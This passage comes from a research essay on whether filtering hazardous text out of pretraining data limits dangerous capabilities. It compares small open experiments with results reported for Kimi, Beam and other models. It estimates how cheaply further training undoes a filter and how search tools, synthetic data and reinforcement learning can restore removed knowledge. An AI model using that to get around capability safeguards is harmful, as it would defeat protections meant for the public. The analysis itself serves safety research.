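The measure also favours token filtering, because loss masking stops the model from being trained on the predictions that the measure scores. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the largest models on medical exam questions as well. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of questions and did not do noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine. When the models wrote their own answers to health questions, token filtering reduced answer quality much more than document filtering did.

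### Does filtering matter more in larger models?

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They removed code in the programming language Lisp and text on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, but kept virology papers in the training data.

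Roland and colleagues used a compute ratio, which is close to the inverse of the slowdown. A ratio of 0.5 means the filtered model predicts text on a subject as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through its training. As the models grew, the ratio fell for the removed subjects but stayed fairly steady for general text and virology. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn the details of each subject, which they can't do if text on that subject has been removed.

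Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral sequences widened with each increase in model size, and it kept growing during training. The growth during training matters because current models train for far longer, relative to their size, than most models in these studies.

The three studies agree on the direction but share several weaknesses. None repeated its largest runs with different seeds, and none tested models that were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning or could use tools. All three relied heavily on measures of how well a model predicts text or protein sequences, which is only loosely related to whether it could help someone cause harm.

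Filtered models can still improve with size while the gap between them and unfiltered models widens. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their models' predictions about viral mutations agreed with laboratory results. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. A developer who compares each filtered model only with its unfiltered counterpart could therefore conclude that the filter works better with every release, even as the released models become more dangerous.

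The studies disagree about how model size affects the training needed to undo a filter. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less further training to recover, as a share of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for predicting viral proteins, though restoring their 3-billion-parameter model still took under $80 of computing, or about 0.4 per cent of what pretraining had required. If the same share applied to Beam, which is a big assumption, undoing a filter would cost nearly $50,000. That would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group that could get the right text.

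### What developers say about their own filters

The evidence from companies is more limited. OpenAI says it filtered weapons-related text for gpt-oss, but it has not released an unfiltered version. Anthropic compared filtered and unfiltered models but released neither.

Reflection lists the kinds of text it filtered out of Beam's pretraining data, including near-duplicates, not-safe-for-work material and sensitive personal information. It plans to add detection "for individual harms", which suggests that Beam's data had no dedicated filter for subjects such as biological weapons. The description omits how much text the safety filters removed and how many mistakes they made.

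Reflection also tested Beam and 12 other open models on molecular biology. Beam got 48.5 per cent of the questions right and came eighth. This score is a rough measure of how much biology Beam knows, but it doesn't show the effect of the filters. Measuring that would also require the score of an unfiltered Beam, which isn't public and might have been 48 per cent or 60. The other 12 models can't stand in for an unfiltered Beam, because they differ from Beam in size, data and post-training as well as in filtering.

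Moonshot has come closest to publishing a measurement of how removing training data affects a large model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, but tried to keep general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 per cent on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures.

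This evidence is valuable because the model is hundreds of times larger than any in the open experiments. As expected, the filter raised the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the filtered model still succeeded at four-fifths of the test and did better than its predecessor, which fits the idea that hacking depends mostly on general programming skill.

The timing of the filter could also explain why the drop was fairly small. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed the material from midtraining and reinforcement learning. If the pretraining text still contained it, the model could already have learned it. Outsiders can't check this explanation or repeat the comparison, because the test is internal and Moonshot has given few details of the other version.

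NIST, the American standards agency, has published results from a joint US and British evaluation of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Running the same test on the released K3.1 Pro could show whether it is dangerous, which is what a government most needs to know, but not whether a low score came from the filter or from a weaker model.

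### Why small baselines are still useful

Researchers running a small open experiment know what they changed, so they can usually trace a large difference between two models to the missing text. Moonshot's result is more relevant to current models, but outsiders can't rule out other differences between the two versions. A small experiment can therefore give better evidence about the cause, even if it is less useful for estimating the size of the effect in a large model.

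Other teams can also repeat the work and look for mistakes. The clues in the WMDP-Bio answer options and the odd swings on LAMBADA became known because O'Brien and colleagues published so much detail.

The teams' results agree, which is encouraging, but the teams are less independent than they look. Rathi works at Anthropic, which also supplied computing power for Roland and colleagues' scaling experiments. Both studies also took most or all of their web text from FineWeb-Edu. The protein study is more independent in this respect because it used a different kind of data and a different training method.

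Some aspects of training also change smoothly with size. The K2-Horizon team trained four of its models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens. The team adjusted the training settings for each model's size, and the loss curves had almost the same shape when put on a common scale. This makes it more plausible that researchers could extrapolate a filter's effect on loss from a series of small models. They would need several sizes, since two models aren't enough to show a trend.

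Results about facts that come from few documents are probably the most likely to carry over to the largest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

### Where small baselines could mislead

A large model may need much less text than a small one to learn the same thing. Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering works better as models grow, up to some size, and then works worse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous technique from the few examples that a filter missed, or from a few more found with a search tool. It might also work out the missing facts from general science. Nobody has observed such a turning point for a safety filter, but the published scaling studies stop at 5 billion parameters, and it could easily lie above that size.

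Findings about quality filters have reversed with scale before. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, the larger models eventually did better when trained on raw web text than on filtered text, but a model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of this for most of the filters. The paper predicts that the raw 240-trillion-token DCLM-Pool could overtake one filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 300,000 times the compute used to pretrain Beam, so this particular reversal is a long way off.

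Search tools are a more immediate problem because the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could already use facts in their prompts, and current models can search for those facts themselves. A test without tools would therefore greatly overstate how much the filter protects the model's users.

A company that filters a subject out of its web pages may also bring back some of the knowledge by adding trillions of tokens of synthetic text from a model that knows the subject. The company can run the same filter over the synthetic text, but a filter tuned on web pages and scientific papers may miss the subject in a worked solution or a piece of code. Reinforcement learning can also restore what the filter removed, since a model can learn to find software flaws through practice without having read about them.

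The effects of post-training may also depend on model size. Reflection used the same safety data and training recipe on models with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters. The larger model wrongly refused harmless requests about half as often, but was slightly worse at refusing harmful ones.

The kind of filter also affects how well a model learns when to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model pretrained on data with medical tokens removed learned this better than the one pretrained on unfiltered data. The model pretrained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

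Work on image generators suggests that ordinary post-training can weaken a filter's effect. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), fine-tuning on only safe images increased the rate of unsafe output from every model tested, whatever its pretraining data. Image generators may be a poor guide to language models, though, because harmless fine-tuning left the differences between Tice and colleagues' models mostly intact.

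Old web text is a particular problem for research on how AI assistants behave. DCLM-Pool contains only crawls from before 2023, so it has very little of the public's reaction to ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, and nothing about the AI agents that followed. Tice and colleagues took most of their models' web text from it. A corpus collected today contains far more text about AI, including detailed reports of real misbehaviour, and removing that text could have a larger or different effect. The biology results should stay valid for longer, because textbook virology has changed much less.

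Finally, test scores can change sharply even when the loss curve is smooth. During midtraining, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, suddenly fell by about 28 percentage points and had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. Its loss showed no matching jump. A researcher who compared a filtered model with only that checkpoint could have reached a badly wrong conclusion. Testing several neighbouring checkpoints reduces this risk and takes little extra work.

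### Ways to narrow the gap

Larger open releases help because outsiders can use them as baselines. The K2-Horizon team has published 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data. Someone could filter that data, train one of the models again from scratch, and compare it with the original. For the 3.7-billion-parameter model, this would take about 22 times as much compute as one *Deep Ignorance* run. The smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, would take about as much compute as one such run, but it is far smaller than the largest models.

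An experiment that filters only the midtraining text needs much less compute. Ai2 has released a checkpoint of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from before midtraining, along with the 100 billion tokens it was trained on next. Repeating one midtraining run on a filtered version of that text would take about 2 × 10²² operations, slightly less than training a *Deep Ignorance* model from scratch. Researchers could therefore study a model almost five times larger with the same compute, and the filtered and unfiltered versions would share their entire pretraining. However, the filtered model would keep whatever it had already learned about the subject. The experiment would show the effect of late filtering, which is useful to know if companies such as Moonshot rely on it.

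The best evidence would come from developers who train large models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. If the filter removed a harmless proxy topic such as medicine, the company could release both versions. With offensive hacking or virology, publishing the unfiltered weights would release the capabilities that filtering is meant to prevent, but the company could let a body such as the UK AI Security Institute test both versions in private and publish the difference. Moonshot already has two versions that it could submit.

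Roland and colleagues' method could produce such pairs with less compute. They add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. Training on text about that subject always updates the module, but updates the shared part of the model only some of the time. Switching the module off then removes most of the knowledge. In their experiment, one training run covered five combinations of subjects that would have needed five runs with ordinary filtering.

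The method also works better than ordinary filtering when some labels are missing. When only half of the training data had labels, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 with ordinary filtering and 0.60 with the modules.

A model with its module switched off only approximates one that never saw the text, because the shared part has learned from some of it. It stayed close to a model trained on filtered data at every size up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether the separation remains after post-training, so a developer would have to compare the two versions again then.
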